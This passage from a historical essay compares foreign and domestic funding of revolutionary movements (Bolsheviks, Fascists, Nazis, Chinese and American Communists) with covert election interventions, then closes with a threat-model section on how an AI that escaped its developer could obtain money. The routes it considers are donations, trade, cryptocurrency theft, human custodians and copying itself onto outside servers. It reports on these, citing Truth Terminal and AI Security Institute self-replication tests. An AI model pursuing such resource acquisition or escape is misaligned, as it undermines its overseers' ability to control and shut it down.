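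O'Rourke's explanation is that weak rebels need a great deal of help, and large operations are hard to hide. Herbert Weisshart, a CIA officer who worked on several of them, estimated that the security police had even odds of having penetrated an anti-Soviet cell of just ten people. If every recruit carried the same independent risk, a network of 50 would stay clean with a probability of only

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent.

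Other scholars have studied outside help in civil wars, whether secret or open. Patrick Regan examined 150 conflicts between 1945 and 1999 and reported in 2002 that outside interventions tended to lengthen wars. Dylan Balch-Lindsay and Andrew Enterline found in 2000 that wars lasted especially long when outsiders helped both sides about equally. This agrees with O'Rourke's view that American and Soviet efforts in non-aligned countries often cancelled each other out. But some of the apparent lengthening probably reflects which wars outsiders join. Very short wars end before weapons can arrive, so outsiders mostly join wars that would have been long anyway.

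The evidence that sponsors lose control of recipients is stronger. In a 2010 article, Idean Salehyan treated support for rebels as delegation, in which a government saves its own soldiers but gives up some say over how the war is fought. The Senate committee that investigated American assassination plots in the 1970s concluded that officials had expected to control the dissidents they supported but could not. The Soviet loss of control over the Chinese Nationalists is an extreme example.

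O'Rourke found that even when covert operations succeeded, about half of the leaders the United States installed later lost power violently. Leaders who did what Washington wanted looked like puppets at home, and those who did not soon quarrelled with their sponsor. Countries where an operation succeeded were no less likely than others to get into a militarised dispute with the United States, and no more likely to vote with it at the United Nations.

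### Three percentage points

Dov Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016) covers 938 competitive national elections in 148 countries between 1946 and 2000. Levin found 117 interventions by the United States and by the Soviet Union or Russia, nearly two-thirds of them covert. The interventions included campaign money, forged documents, and public threats to cut off aid.

To estimate what an intervention was worth, he first needed to know how the parties would have done without it. He used a statistical model that predicted the governing party's share of the vote from its share at the previous election, economic growth, the number of parties and other conditions. He then added a variable with three values:

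- 1 if a great power helped the governing party,
- −1 if it helped a challenger, and
- 0 if it did not intervene.

In the 698 elections with enough data, help from a great power raised the vote share of the side that received it by about 3.2 percentage points on average. The margin of error gives a range of about 0.8 to 5.6 points.

For covert help alone, the estimate was 2.3 points, with a range from −0.5 to 5. Some versions of the model showed a clearer covert effect, but the range in the main version includes zero, so secret help may have had no effect on average. The estimate for open help was 5.4 points. Levin concluded that open help works better because a great power can make promises and threats directly to voters. That is plausible, but the 3.2-point gap between the two estimates has a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way, so it could be chance.

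If an average effect of 2.3 points comes entirely from votes moving from one main party to the other, the gap between them changes by twice as much, or 4.6 points. A sponsor can then expect to change the winner only if its party would otherwise have lost by less than 4.6 points.

Levin estimates that covert Soviet help in India's 1977 election raised the vote of Indira Gandhi's Congress party from 32.3 to 34.5 per cent and saved it about 11 seats. This was far too little to change the result, as Congress still lost more than 150 seats and the opposing Janata party won an outright majority.

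In Israel's 1992 election, the United States worked against the prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir. Levin estimates that Shamir's Likud party lost 5.4 points as a result, or five or six of the 120 seats in parliament. The left-wing opposition won an absolute majority by one seat, so the intervention may have changed the government even if it had only a third of its estimated effect.

Levin also treats West Germany's election of 1972 as a case where the intervention was decisive, but his own figures suggest otherwise. He estimates that without Soviet help Willy Brandt's Social Democrats would have won 216 seats instead of 230, against 236 for the Christian Democrats, and that Brandt would probably have lost the chancellorship. That leaves 44 of the 496 seats for the Free Democrats, who were Brandt's coalition partners. Together the two parties would have had

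216 + 44 = 260 seats,

still a majority. Brandt had already governed since 1969 with fewer seats than the Christian Democrats.

### Italy, with money on both sides

Italy is a useful test because both superpowers paid parties there for decades and some of the records are now public. In the election of April 1948, Alcide De Gasperi's Christian Democrats and their smaller centre allies faced an alliance of Communists and Socialists. Intel Today's *CIA Covert Ops in Italy Lasted Long After the 1948 Elections* (2017) reports that the CIA has admitted giving the centre parties one million dollars. If an Italian industrial worker earned roughly 600 dollars a year, this was worth about 1,700 years of one worker's wages. By that measure, it was slightly less than the fund that German industrialists promised Hitler in February 1933.

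Mark Wyatt, a CIA officer who worked on the operation, confirmed in an interview published by the National Security Archive that the agency gave money to Christian Democrats. Its officers handed over bags of cash at secret meetings.

Wyatt also believed that the Soviets had spent more than the Americans, and his interviewer mentioned a figure of up to eight million dollars a month. Over five months, that would come to as much as 40 million dollars. No Soviet document supports that total, which is about nine times what Soviet leaders allotted to two Italian parties in 1969.

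The centre won 62 per cent of the vote in Italy's 1948 election. Palmiro Togliatti, the Communist leader, blamed his defeat on "brutal foreign intervention". The intervention was unusually large, since the United States also used economic aid and public pressure, but it would have had to add more than 12 points to the centre's vote to give it a majority, which is more than twice Levin's average for open help.

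The money may have mattered more in 1953, when the CIA paid again and the centre coalition won only 49.8 per cent of the vote. *Shots from a Luce Cannon*, a declassified draft history from the US Defense Department, explains that a new electoral law would have given the coalition almost two-thirds of the seats if it had won a bare majority of votes. Instead, it kept a majority of just 16 seats. Frank Wisner, who ran the CIA's covert operations, claimed that the setback would have been "a rout" without the agency's money. He was judging his own programme, as Kühlmann was when he told the Kaiser about the Bolsheviks. But if the money was worth even Levin's 2.3 points, the coalition would probably have lost its majority without it.

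Open American pressure may have hurt the centrist coalition in Italy's 1953 election. Ten days before the vote, the American ambassador, Clare Boothe Luce, warned in a speech in Milan of "grave consequences" for cooperation between the two countries if Italy fell to totalitarianism of the right or left. Her British counterpart thought the speech might have done more harm than good. The coalition missed winning bonus seats in parliament by about one vote in every 500.

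American covert aid to Italy continued into the early 1960s at about five million dollars a year, according to the Society of American Archivists' *National Security Archive publishes study showing that CIA covert aid to Italy* (2017). The government still withholds many of the exact figures. For example, censors have removed the sums from a mid-1960s document, available on the FAS website, in which an American official in Rome recommends cutting covert spending in Italy by 35 per cent in a year.

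On the Soviet side, the Bukovsky Archive's *International Fund* (2017) describes Politburo papers on a fund for foreign left-wing parties. In 1969 the Italian Communist Party and a smaller socialist party were to receive at least 4.4 million dollars between them. The papers are evidence that the money was allocated, and Mikhail Gorbachev later gave some evidence that such payments were made. In The Moscow Times' *Gorbachev Speaks Out*, he says that he sometimes signed the authorisations himself. By 1983 Moscow was also using trade. *PCI funding* (2016), from the same archive, shows the Politburo passing a request from its "Italian Friends" to the Ministry of Foreign Trade.

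By the 1970s Soviet money was a small part of the party's income. The CIA's *Financing of the Italian Communist Party* put that income at 40 to 44 million dollars in 1974, of which more than 16 million came from the Italian state under a new law on party funding. The agency thought that between four and 7.5 million had gone undeclared. Even if every undeclared dollar came from Moscow, the Soviet share was at most about

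7.5 ÷ 44 ≈ 17 per cent.

This estimate deserves some trust because the CIA had no reason to make the party look independent. Historians are still studying the Soviet payments, and *Smoke from Moscow. Soviet Funding to the Italian Communists* (Quagliariello, 2025) begins by surveying what they have written.

Gorbachev also claimed that the other side had spent 10 billion dollars to keep the Italian Communists out of power. Spending at five million dollars a year would take 2,000 years to reach that total. He may have been counting economic aid, or guessing.

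### Likely winners, desperate cases and secrets

Sponsors choose whom to help, and researchers see only the cases that come to light, which can distort O'Rourke's and Levin's results in either direction.

| What happens | How it makes covert help look |
|---|---|
| Sponsors choose likely winners | More effective than it is |
| Sponsors rescue desperate clients | Less effective than it is |
| Failed operations stay secret | More effective than it is |
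| Successful operations stay secret | Less effective than it is |

Levin argues that likely winners seldom get help because they refuse it. A candidate in Venezuela's 1958 election, for example, turned down an American offer because he was sure he would win. But O'Rourke's examples of France, Italy and Japan show that parties with a lead sometimes took the money. Levin tested for the problem by comparing elections with interventions to similar elections without them, and the effect was slightly larger, at 3.5 points. But he matched them on conditions such as economic growth, which cannot capture everything a sponsor learns from private polls and local politicians. A review of his later book, published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, says that separating the effect of interventions from other influences on voters is extremely difficult, including in Levin's own attempts.

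Levin's data also include desperate clients such as Boris Yeltsin, who had about 8 per cent support in the polls before the 1996 campaign. The United States helped him both openly and secretly, and he won. On average, though, the ten interventions that combined open and secret help were associated with a loss of about 10 points of the vote. Levin suggests that sponsors used both kinds of help mainly for clients in serious trouble, which is a more likely explanation than the help itself reducing their vote by that much.

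Comparisons between sponsored and unsponsored rebels are probably biased in both directions. Salehyan, Kristian Gleditsch and David Cunningham found in 2011 that moderately strong groups were the most likely to receive foreign support. The strongest groups had less need of a sponsor and the weakest could not find one, so the unsponsored groups include both.

If secrecy hid 20 operations from O'Rourke, the true success rate was between 30 per cent (25 out of 84, if all 20 failed) and 54 per cent (45 out of 84, if all 20 succeeded). She could well have missed successes, because failed operations tend to end in arrests and scandals, while a party that won with secret money has good reason to keep quiet. Levin reduced the problem by using sources the sponsors did not control, such as KGB files that a defector smuggled out and the memoirs of a former CIA officer. Several of these sources exposed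 failures. He limited his study to the two superpowers because other governments, such as those of France, Britain and China, have revealed much less.

People still apply these averages to new cases. War on the Rocks cites the 39 per cent figure in arguing that covert regime change is harder than policymakers think. The caution is reasonable, but the figure combines elections that the recipients might have won anyway with rebellions that had almost no chance of succeeding. Levin discussed Donald Trump's open attempt to influence an Argentine election in an interview with the Ralph Bunche Institute. One election cannot settle whether such attempts work, for the same reasons that make the 117 cases hard to interpret.

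Both studies also contain very little about early money. Levin told E-International Relations that great powers intervene in elections only when a local politician agrees to work with them, and he found that they can rarely create a significant party from nothing. Most of the recipients he counted therefore already had voters and an organisation. An effect of a few points of the vote is a poor guide to what a subsidy does for a party with fifty members, such as the Chinese Communists in 1921.

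## What the rivals were given, and the cases side by side

Russia's Provisional Government, the conservative parties in Germany and the Chinese Nationalists all had rich backers and still lost, which suggests that having more money did not decide these contests.

### Allied money in Russia, 1917

The United States offered the Provisional Government a loan on 3 April 1917, three days before declaring war on Germany. The Office of the Historian's *Offer of a credit to the Russian Provisional Government, April 3, 1917* lists the credits that followed: $100 million in May for supplies, $75 million in July to pay Russian forces in Finland, $100 million in August and $50 million in October. Leffingwell (1918) reported in *The Assistant Secretary of the Treasury (Leffingwell) to the Secretary of State* that the Treasury had lent $187.7 million of this $325 million, or 58 per cent, by 3 January 1918.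 At the pre-war exchange rate, that was about 790 million marks, roughly thirty times what the German Foreign Ministry had spent on all its Russian schemes since 1914.

Some of what the loans bought never reached Russia. A news report on Project1917, from the days after the Bolshevik takeover, describes American officials holding supplies on the docks until they knew who would receive them. According to *Russian gold*, Russia had also shipped £68 million in gold to England by February 1917. That was about $330 million, slightly more than all the American credits.

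The loans are hard to compare with the German subsidies because they went to a state that had millions of soldiers to supply. They were also made on the understanding that Russia would keep fighting, which was what many of those soldiers least wanted to do, while the Bolsheviks could promise peace without borrowing anything.

Propaganda money makes a fairer comparison. William Boyce Thompson, a copper magnate who led the American Red Cross mission in Petrograd, agreed to give two million dollars to a committee that would run its own press and send out lecturers with film shows in support of the war. Historians usually credit him with spending one million. At the pre-war rate this was

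1 million × 4.2 = 4.2 million marks,

not far below the five million marks that the German Treasury approved in April for political purposes in Russia. The president approved of Thompson's gift. Wilson, in *Woodrow Wilson to William B. Thompson*, praised it as the work of a man "concerned only with the success of the human struggle", though he did not mention a sum.

Britain sent the novelist Somerset Maugham to support Alexander Kerensky's government. Spartacus Educational's *Somerset Maugham* says that the British provided $75,000 and the Americans a similar amount. Other popular accounts give about £21,000, or $100,000, so the total is uncertain. Maugham arrived in September, two months before the Bolshevik takeover. He later wrote, as quoted in the Daily Friend, that he had gone "to prevent the Bolshevik Revolution and to keep Russia in the war". According to American Heritage's *When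 Red Storm Broke*, Edgar Sisson, who would buy the forged documents, was still on his way to Petrograd when the Bolsheviks took power.

The pro-war side therefore had about as much foreign money for propaganda in 1917 as the Bolsheviks could plausibly have received, and probably more, but spent it on an unpopular cause.

### The parties that German industry preferred

On 9 January 1928 twelve leaders of German heavy industry met in dinner jackets at the Krupp family's villa outside Essen. They called their secret group the Ruhrlade, and one of its purposes was to pool political money. Turner (1970), in *The Ruhrlade, Secret Cabinet of Heavy Industry in the Weimar Republic*, estimated the iron and steel firms' share of the fund from the records of a single company. It paid 55,830 marks a year from 1928 to 1930 and made about 9 per cent of the group's steel, so the total was roughly

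55,830 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 620,000 marks a year.

The coal firms paid separately. Fritz Springorum, the group's treasurer, wrote in 1933 that coal usually paid 60 per cent of such costs, but his notes on the monthly subsidies show an even split. Depending on the split, heavy industry's fund came to between 1.24 and 1.55 million marks a year, or about 590 to 740 wage-years at 1929 wages. That is more than the 416 wage-years of documented Ruhr gifts to the Nazis in 1932, although some of the fund went to things other than political parties.

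Much of the money went to the conservative German National People's Party (DNVP) and the liberal German People's Party (DVP), which was close to business. The donors got little in return. In 1928 Springorum made the DNVP promise four candidates good places on its national list, and threatened to end the subsidies if it broke the promise. Allies of Alfred Hugenberg, who became the party's leader that autumn, pushed two of the four down the list anyway.

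In 1930 the Ruhrlade began funding at least three more parties, including the new Conservative People's Party. According to a reader's notes on Turner's later book, published by III Publishing, most big-business money went to this party that year. It won about 1 per cent of the vote and four seats, while the Nazis won 107. In 1970 Turner had found no precise record of how the Ruhrlade divided its money, so the party's share is less certain than its election result. Meanwhile, industrialists, banks and a shipping line were covering the losses of one conservative daily, the *Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung*, at a cost of about 1.1 million marks a year.

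In 1932 the Ruhrlade preferred Franz von Papen, then chancellor, to Hitler. Some of its members helped him buy control of a Catholic newspaper, *Germania*. The group also sent campaign money through General Kurt von Schleicher, the defence minister. That November he assured the group that the money had gone to the DVP and the DNVP and that he had receipts, but his surviving papers prove only one payment, of 50,000 marks to the DVP. In that month's election the DNVP gained about a dozen seats and the Nazis lost 34, but the two parties supporting Papen still had only about a tenth of the vote.

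Schönbach would object that this evidence comes mainly from the iron and steel firms, and that the coal owners were politically more aggressive. He is probably right that they differed, but both groups paid Hitler's rivals. Even in March 1933, with Hitler in office, the iron and steel firms made a large part of their election money, perhaps all of it, available to Papen. *Fritz Springorum und die Hoesch AG 1920*, by Kukuck, starts by assuming that leading industrialists had no common will in these years, which is consistent with a fund spread over half a dozen quarrelling parties.

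### American aid to the Chinese Nationalists

In March 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, put American aid to China since Japan's surrender at "over $2 billion", in a letter that Utley, in *The China Story*, quotes. A group of senators attacked the figure that August. According to a press release held by History Nebraska (1949), they complained that

- it included civilian relief that had gone to Communist areas as well,
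- officials had overvalued the arms,
- some of the surplus equipment had no combat value, and
- General George Marshall had himself put an embargo on arms for the Nationalists.

Acheson wanted to show that his government had done enough and the senators wanted to show that it had not, so the useful figure for weapons lies somewhere below his. Notes on a 1952 textbook, III Publishing's *China and the United States of America*, help to narrow it down. They put military aid under the wartime lend-lease programme at $700 million between September 1945 and October 1946, about half of it spent on moving Nationalist troops to the north and east. An American law of 1948 added $125 million in military aid and $338 million in economic aid. A further $500 million in export credits never reached China. Leaving out transport, military aid under these two headings came to

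350 + 125 = 475 million dollars,

not counting the surplus that the Nationalists bought cheaply.

Some of this aid came far too late. A memorandum in the Truman Library (1949) lists equipment under the $125 million grants that was still waiting for shipment on 1 November 1949, a month after Mao proclaimed the People's Republic, including 100 light tanks, 100 scout cars, 1,000 automatic rifles and 25,000 mortar shells. A sponsor's weapons can also help the side it is trying to defeat. The Communists captured much of the Nationalists' equipment, and by their own count they got more rifles that way than from the Soviet Union.

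### Moscow's other clients

The Soviet government that funded the Chinese parties also funded attempts at revolution that failed. In the late summer of 1923, with the German currency collapsing, Soviet leaders decided that Germany was ready for revolution. They sent the German Communist Party military advisers and money for weapons, though the sum is uncertain. The party had nearly 300,000 members, more than the Bolsheviks claimed in August 1917. On 21 October the party's leaders asked a workers' conference in Chemnitz to back a general strike, got no support from the Social Democrats and called off the rising. Communists in Hamburg rose anyway, and about a hundred people died before the police regained control. The German army still obeyed its officers, unlike much of the Russian army in 1917.

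The American Communists' requests survive in unusual detail. In August 1920 the United Communist Party's *Financial Needs of the American Delegation* (1920) asked the Comintern for $210,000: $100,000 for a daily newspaper, $35,000 for legal defence, and $25,000 each for a printing plant, books and travelling organisers. Someone in Moscow converted the total into gold roubles, cut it by about half in the margin, and finally wrote down 50,000 roubles, or $25,000. The party got 12 per cent of its request and did not start a daily newspaper that year.

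It was also hard to get the money across the Atlantic. Finnish police caught the Communist journalist John Reed with $1,500 in cash and 102 diamonds worth about $14,000. Another courier, John Anderson, lost perhaps $25,000 in diamonds at the border, and the party put him on trial for it.

In *Receipt for Comintern Subsidies, 1919-1921* (Weinstone, 2007), Will Weinstone, the party's executive secretary, confirmed to Moscow in January 1922 that American Communists had received $25,000 in January 1920, $25,000 that October and $30,000 for an agency that also worked in Canada and Mexico. Tim Davenport, who edited the document, adds that one of the agency's members ran off with its remaining cash. If an American factory worker earned roughly $1,350 in 1920, the $50,000 for the parties themselves equaled about 37 years of one worker's pay.

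Three historians, Harvey Klehr, John Earl Haynes and Fridrikh Firsov, had given a far larger total. In 1995 they added up four Comintern entries for America, 2,728,000 roubles in valuables, and called this several million dollars. Davenport objected that the entries do not say which kind of rouble they mean. Reed's arrest offers a check, because he had signed for 1,008,000 roubles and was carrying $15,500. If he still had everything, each rouble was worth about 1.5 cents, and the four entries together come to

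2,728,000 × 15,500 ÷ 1,008,000 ≈ $42,000.

Davenport is almost certainly right about the scale.

### The cases in one table

The early sums below are examples, not totals, and the American column covers only the years to 1921.

| | Bolsheviks | Italian Fascists | Nazis | Chinese Communists | American Communists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early sum | 50,000 roubles, 1905 | 20,000 lire, 1914 | 60,000 marks, 1920 | 16,655 yuan, 1921–22 | $50,000, 1920 |
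| Its source | Merchant | Businessman | German army | Comintern | Comintern |
| Wage-years | 200 | 20 | 6 | 93 | 37 |
| Support in kind | Passage across Germany | Lorries, rifles, police tolerance | Training and weapons until 1923 | Advisers, Japanese arms, a base in Manchuria | Little |
| Outside help peaked | Spring 1917 | 1921–22 | Early 1933 | 1945–46 | 1920–21 |
| Members then | 24,000, rising to 80,000 | 20,000, rising to about 190,000 | Over 800,000 | 1.2 million | Roughly 10,000 |
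| Rivals' funds | $188 million in American loans | Socialists probably richer in 1919 | Most of heavy industry's fund, Social Democrats' dues | Up to $2 billion in American aid | Far larger |
| Evidence of receipt | Passage certain, cash weak | Strong | Strong for some gifts | Strong | Strong |
| Evidence of effect | Passage fairly strong, cash weak | Strong for police tolerance | Fair to 1923, weak for 1930–32 | Strong for 1921–22, fairly strong for Manchuria | Weak |

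All four winners had outside help, and in each case some of the early money paid for publications. The sums were small, and most of them look replaceable. Mussolini could ask several industrialists, and the Bolsheviks had other rich admirers and were willing to rob banks. The Chinese Communists are the exception, since they raised almost nothing themselves.

The money that movements received at their peak mostly came after they had begun to succeed. The coal owners' regular payments to the Nazis and the campaign fund of 1933 both came after the party's electoral breakthrough. Italian landowners paid for Fascist squads while the movement was growing ninefold, so the money and the growth reinforced each other. Lenin's passage through Germany, by contrast, came just before the Bolsheviks' membership grew tenfold.

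The help that is hardest to dismiss was government action rather than money. Only Germany could give Lenin quick passage to Russia, only the Soviet army could keep Chiang's troops out of Manchurian ports, and only Italian officials could decide not to arrest Fascists. A richer rival could not have bought this help from anyone else, and the movements could not have paid for it with dues.

### Badly spent, or too late

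Someone who believes that money decides the outcome could argue that the rivals wasted theirs or got it too late. Plenty of evidence supports this. Tanks were still awaiting shipment in November 1949, supplies sat on American docks, and Maugham had only two months in Petrograd.

But much of the rivals' money came early enough to help them. German industry was paying the DNVP and the DVP in 1928, when the Nazis had 2.6 per cent of the vote. The first American credit to Russia came almost six months before the Bolshevik takeover. The lend-lease aid of 1945 and 1946 put Chiang's troops into Manchuria's main cities. They were winning there in June 1946 and lost the region more than two years later.

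The claim that the losing side wasted its money is harder to answer because it can be made about any defeat. If we call money well spent only when the side that spent it wins, no defeat can count as evidence against the power of money. The claim is more meaningful when someone could have identified the waste beforehand, as with a subsidy to a party that would win four seats. But in that case, judgement and a popular cause mattered more than the size of the fund.

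Our choice of cases also makes money look less important than it is. Lenin, Mussolini, Hitler and Mao are famous partly because they began small and beat established opponents, who tended to be richer. Few people write about a rich governing party defeating a poor sect. The American Communists are closer to this ordinary case, and they lost to opponents with far more money. The comparison therefore refutes the claim that the richer side always wins, but we can't use it to estimate how often the richer side does win. It also doesn't show that a movement can do without money, since all four winning movements had enough to keep their organisers and printers working before they grew large.

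## How an AI could come by money

Most of the money that kept the Bolsheviks and the Chinese Communists going in their early years paid for people's time. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control would first have to rent, steal or borrow computers to run on. It would then need money for anything it could not do online, and might look for it in the same places the human movements did.

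| What the movements had | What an AI might have instead |
|---|---|
| Dues and gifts | Donations from people it talks to |
| Party businesses | Pay for work, or profits from trade |
| Robbery | Theft of cryptocurrency |
| Treasurers and couriers | Digital wallets, or people who hold money for it |
| Safe passage | A copy of itself on somebody else's computers |
| Territory | Its developer's data centres |

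### A gift of bitcoin

The best-known gift to an AI went to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey released on the social network X in the spring of 2024. Ayrey had further trained Llama, Meta's freely available language model, on his conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. The bot posted crude jokes and promoted an invented religion. That summer the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it and offered it a grant. According to the Daily Dot, the bot answered with a budget that included a better processor, 10,000 to 15,000 dollars for more training, 20,000 to 30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent it about 50,000 dollars in bitcoin on 9 July, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024).

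In October an unknown person created a cryptocurrency token named after the bot's religion, and admirers sent the bot some. The Information reports that it began promoting the token without any prompting from Ayrey. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, puts its holding at about 1.93 million tokens. When the price first peaked at 52 cents, they were worth

1.93 million × 0.52 ≈ 1 million dollars.

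MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* gives a much larger figure, 66 million dollars. At that value, each of the 1.93 million tokens would have been worth about 34 dollars, forty times the highest price Lazar records, so the figure is wrong unless the bot also had large holdings besides the tokens.

People clearly sent the money, but it is less clear that an AI received it. According to MDZ, when Andreessen asked where to send the bitcoin, the bot posted an address that did not exist, and Ayrey supplied a real wallet before the money was lost. Ayrey also chose which posts the bot would answer and removed racist ones. Lazar writes that the bot could act only through Ayrey, whom he calls "the agent's agent". Ayrey himself held about 1.25 million of the tokens. Andreessen's gift may have been a grant to an artist whose project he enjoyed, as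 The Information describes it.

Ayrey sees it differently. He told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf by "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". If that is true, the model had gained a willing human assistant, who was more useful to it than the bitcoin. But Ayrey was promoting a project that had made him money, and he could have found the model funny without being controlled by it.

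### Donations of up to a pound

One rich man's whim is weak evidence about fundraising in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers recruited 2,888 people online and gave each a £1 bonus. Some then had a text conversation, typically about ten minutes long, with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone chose how much of the pound to give to Save the Children.

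| Conversation partner | Participants | Average donation above the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p |
| Canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p |

Claude was therefore about 3.2 times as effective as the canvassers. (The figure in an earlier version of the preprint was nearly three times.) The gap of 14.7p has a margin of error of about 3.4p either way, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The canvassers had good reason to try hard, as they earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. But the format suited the AI, because the canvassers had to type every reply and could not paste in prepared text. In another of the experiments, on political opinions, an AI that had to write as slowly and briefly as a human did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

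The sums were tiny. Claude's conversations raised about

1,528 × £0.213 ≈ £325

more than they would have if those people had been in the control group. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of someone's attention cost £2, more than nine times what Claude added to the average donation. An AI raising money for itself would have to find people willing to listen for nothing. It would also be asking for their own money, not a pound they had just received, and for a cause less popular than Save the Children.

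The result is least informative about dues, which were valuable because the same people paid them every month. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another pound and asked them again to donate. By then, neither Claude's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on what people gave. Perhaps an AI that talked to its supporters every week could keep them giving, as the Nazi branch in Schwabing did with its collection box, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future research.

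### A shop in the lunchroom

An AI may earn a steadier income by selling things than by asking for gifts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office run by a version of Claude named Claudius. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. In the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, provided software for tracking customers and stock, and made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

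The business was still very small. Another copy of Claude, acting as chief executive, reported in an internal message that the quarter's revenue so far was 2,649.20 dollars against a target of 15,000. That revenue was about two weeks' pay for an American worker, before subtracting the cost of the goods. The chief executive also miscalculated the amount still to be earned by about 64 dollars. Claudius was about to sign a contract to supply onions at a fixed future price when an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius also offered another employee work as a security guard at ten dollars an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

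Anthropic's staff and its partner, Andon Labs, stacked the shelves, delivered the goods and got Claudius out of bad deals. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so a human had to approve each purchase. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bargained over employees' belongings and closed deals without asking anyone first, though the employees still supplied the goods. These trials show that a model can handle much of the routine work of buying and selling, but they are poor evidence that it could have supported itself financially without human help. The models tested are now about a year old.

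An AI could steal money without needing willing customers. In December 2025 researchers working with Anthropic reported that AI models had written attacks worth 4.6 million dollars on simulated copies of real cryptocurrency contracts. This prompted the columnist Levine (2025), in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*, to call stealing "a great answer" for a fictional money-making superintelligence. The simulations didn't test whether an AI could spend what it stole, and spending the proceeds was the Bolsheviks' main difficulty after the Tiflis robbery.

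### Who holds the money

An AI may need somebody else to take possession of its money, as Elizabeth Schmidt needed a respectable husband to collect her inheritance. It has no legal identity, so it cannot open an ordinary bank account or sign a lease in its own name. A cryptocurrency wallet requires no identity document, but most landlords and suppliers want ordinary money from a person or a company. Ayrey said he planned to give Truth Terminal legal authority over its wallet, but Lazar doubted that this would convince the American tax authorities.

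Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* reports that the developer Sigil Wen announced the first AI to pay for its own existence, improve itself and copy itself without human intervention, though this is his description of his own product. He said that AI was now held back by a lack of permission, because the internet is designed for human users. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that putting more distance between humans and AI was bad for the world. He also pointed out that such "sovereign" agents depend on models run by large centralised companies.

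A lawsuit over another project is a reason to be suspicious of such claims. According to Cryptoast's *ElizaOS : Le fondateur déclare le token « mort » après un procès* (2026), investors accused Shaw Walters and his company of advertising a venture fund as run by an independent AI when he and other insiders controlled it. The fund's token had been worth more than 2.6 billion dollars in January 2025. Walters called the investors' demand ridiculous, but settled for all the project's remaining money and declared the token dead in August 2026. The settlement leaves the accusation unproven. If it was true, humans were hiding behind an AI, while people usually fear the reverse. It would also have been wrong to count the fund as money raised by an AI.

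The nearest equivalent to Lenin's train would be for an AI to copy itself onto computers that its developer does not control. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models for the skills this would take, including obtaining money and computing power. In its first results, in April 2025, the best model was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine when given the hardest versions. Models had trouble with the identity checks that financial and cloud computing companies use. That December the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. It cautioned that the test environments were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

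This caution was reasonable, because a real copy would have to keep its server running and paid for while people searched for it. But it applied to the models of 2025, and it may already be out of date if success rates have kept rising as they did over those two years.

### Andreessen's gift in wage-years

The Comintern's payments to the Chinese Communist Party in 1921 and 1922 are good early subsidies to compare with Andreessen's gift, because the party's own accounts record them. For the gift, a year's wages means about 60,000 dollars, roughly what a full-time American worker earned in 2024.

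| Payment | Sum | Wage-years |
|---|---|---|
| Comintern to the Chinese Communists, nine months of 1921–22 | 16,655 yuan | 93 |
| Andreessen to Truth Terminal, July 2024 | 50,000 dollars | 0.8 |

The Comintern's subsidy was more than a hundred times as large. Truth Terminal's tokens were worth about 17 wage-years at their first peak, nearly as much as the businessman Pontremoli advanced for Mussolini's printing press. This was a value on paper, since a large sale might have lowered the price.

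The comparison does not show that an AI would need a hundred times more money than Truth Terminal received. Wage-years measure human labour, and an AI's main expense would be computing power. If one high-end chip rents for about two dollars an hour, another rough figure, a server with eight of them costs 16 dollars an hour, and Andreessen's gift would have run it for

50,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 3,100 hours,

or a little over four months. Such a server can run a large model and hold many conversations at once. For writing leaflets and answering letters, the money would go much further than it did in Shanghai. For printing the leaflets or renting a safe house, it would go no further than any other 50,000 dollars.

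Truth Terminal's case also doesn't show how easily another AI could raise as much, because it is famous for getting rich and nobody keeps a list of the bots that asked for money and received none. Andreessen was paying for entertainment from an experiment with a known human owner. He might have been less generous to an anonymous program that had escaped from a laboratory.

### The developer's computers and customers

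These examples concern an AI that begins outside a large company. People more often worry about a powerful model still running inside one. Such a model starts with data centres that cost billions of dollars, staff who maintain and improve it, and an enormous audience. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, whereas *Pravda* was printing about 90,000 copies a day in the summer of 1917.

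It is therefore wrong to say that a model in this position has "minimal resources". It may own nothing, but its developer has already given it more than any sponsor gave Lenin or Mao, and has paid to put it in front of the people it might want to persuade. Hackenburg's team paid strangers £2 for each ten-minute conversation, which a model that people consult every day would hardly need to do.

The obvious objection is that having access to resources does not give an AI control over them. A model answers users' questions on machines its developer can turn off, and the developer can retrain it or limit what it may do. Mussolini had this kind of access as editor of *Avanti!*, and lost the paper's presses, staff and readers when he broke with the Socialists. The Chinese Communists likewise had to leave Manchuria's railway cities in 1945 on Soviet commanders' orders.

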